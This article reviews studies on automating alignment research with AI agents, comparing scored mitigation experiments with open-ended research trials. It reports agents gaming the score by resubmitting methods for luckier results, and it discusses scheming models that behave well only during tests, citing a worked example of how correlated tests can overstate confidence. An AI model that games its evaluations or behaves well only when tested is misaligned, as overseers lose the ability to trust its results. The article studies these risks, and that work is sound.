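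Another commenter pointed out that the client in the sketch had a good test available even though she couldn't specify what she wanted in advance: she could have looked at a drawing, said what was wrong with it and asked for another. But the commenter conceded that alignment has no equivalent test, because bad solutions can seem convincing. On this view, people can outsource only the parts of alignment research that they already know how to check, whether to AI or to other people.

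Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors too, but they expect those in AI research to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much work that people feel pressure to review it quickly.

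### Starting with research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) proposes starting with the research that is easiest to check. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He calls work "conceptual research" when neither helps much, as with an argument about a danger that nobody can study yet. Because the term depends on how people can check the work, it excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a conceptual breakthrough whose predictions physicists could test.

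Carlsmith argues that automating the first kind of research would help with the second. For example, agents could test which checking methods catch errors planted in philosophical arguments. They could also train models on easy problems and measure how well those models do on harder ones. These experiments would be much less informative if the models were scheming, because they might behave well only during tests.

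One critic of the essay raised the problem of omissions. A researcher can usually check an AI system's claim that a theory is missing a specific important idea, but she can't check its claim that nothing is missing. An AI system trained to produce ideas that people can verify might therefore produce many good ones and still leave out the most important one.

Somebody also has to draw an overall conclusion from the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even correct studies can lead to a badly overconfident conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its new system is scheming, and it runs ten tests. An honest system passes them all, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how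 AI systems behave, and there is a 20 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every test. Ten passes then reduce the probability only to about 17 percent. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar methods don't yet deal with this problem.

Carlsmith responds to such worries by arguing that engineers already judge rockets and nuclear plants safe without waiting for them to fail, because they understand the tested cases well enough to apply what they know to a new one. Much of the disagreement is about whether experiments can give people this kind of understanding of AI systems more capable than themselves.

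*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that the main limits on alignment research are structural barriers, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. Some researchers and forecasters expect the research to speed up as AI systems become more capable, and have concluded that most of the work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. If the paper is right, a cleverer agent and a better-informed client might still not be enough. The managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system, for example, had the information they needed to delay its launch, but they launched it anyway.

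### Ten failures with a score

Anthropic has tested AI agents on the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce one bad behaviour in a small language model. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each with about half an hour of training.

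Chen and colleagues scored each behaviour on three to five public benchmarks. They calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. This favours methods that improve results on every benchmark. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would have an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent. If it made no progress on the third, its score would be zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

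| Behaviour | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Saying something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Complying with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Letting a person's demographic group affect its output | 60% |
| Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
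| Seeking power by harmful or covert means | 41% |
| Making claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents did not know about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. The quality of the work therefore depended partly on the principal's choice of several different tests.

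For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas. Each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The researchers tested the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the people's and agents' results as directly comparable, because the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The researchers add that people at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

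They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference, but the agents in both groups still relied on human understanding of the problem. People had already identified the ten behaviours, and Chen and colleagues had selected the benchmarks and checked them extensively. The agents also read the existing research, and 98 percent of their methods for the problem of giving in to users followed the same published approach. The result therefore isn't clear evidence against Wentworth. It shows that the agents needed little further advice once the score reflected the principal's understanding, not that they could have done without that understanding.

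The agents sometimes gamed the score, as they had in Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong training in April. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier result. None of these attempts became a reported method. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could only create training data, and after about 60 hours its best solution closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. The result is encouraging for weaker systems supervising stronger ones, but Sonnet had been optimising its score on that kind of audit, so it is weaker evidence about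 behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later, narrower title describes the evidence better, because the agents had no target to optimise when a failure had not yet been noticed or measured.

### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that had no such score. Two came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data that no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and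 access to powerful computers. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

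Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting the change from the model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

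The agents' own AI review system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. This suggests that AI systems may be better at criticising research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the system recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

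The clients in this experiment had spent months on the questions and could easily see that the answers were poor, so the main limit on quality was the agents' own judgement. A client who knew nothing about the subject would have received a polished-looking paper with code that reproduced its results. She would still have had some warning, because the agents reported that their own reviewers had rejected the work, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results.

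Two papers are very little evidence. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When the team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it saw most of the same faults, although this agent used more realistic data and spent its whole model budget in just over two days. The team plans to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

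Opus 4.8 did well when it had a score and badly when it had to judge for itself what counted as a good answer. The lack of a score may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a new method every half hour or so and keep the best of about 150, while each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to plan a single project lasting several days.

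A test of Wentworth's claim would have to vary how much the client knows, and neither study did. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that come closer, using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. Non-experts would work with AI agents under different methods of review, and experts would grade the results. If some of the non-experts had a little training in the subject, the experiment could measure how much partial understanding helps. It would still have to use problems that some expert already understands, and there are no such experts yet for the alignment of superhuman systems.
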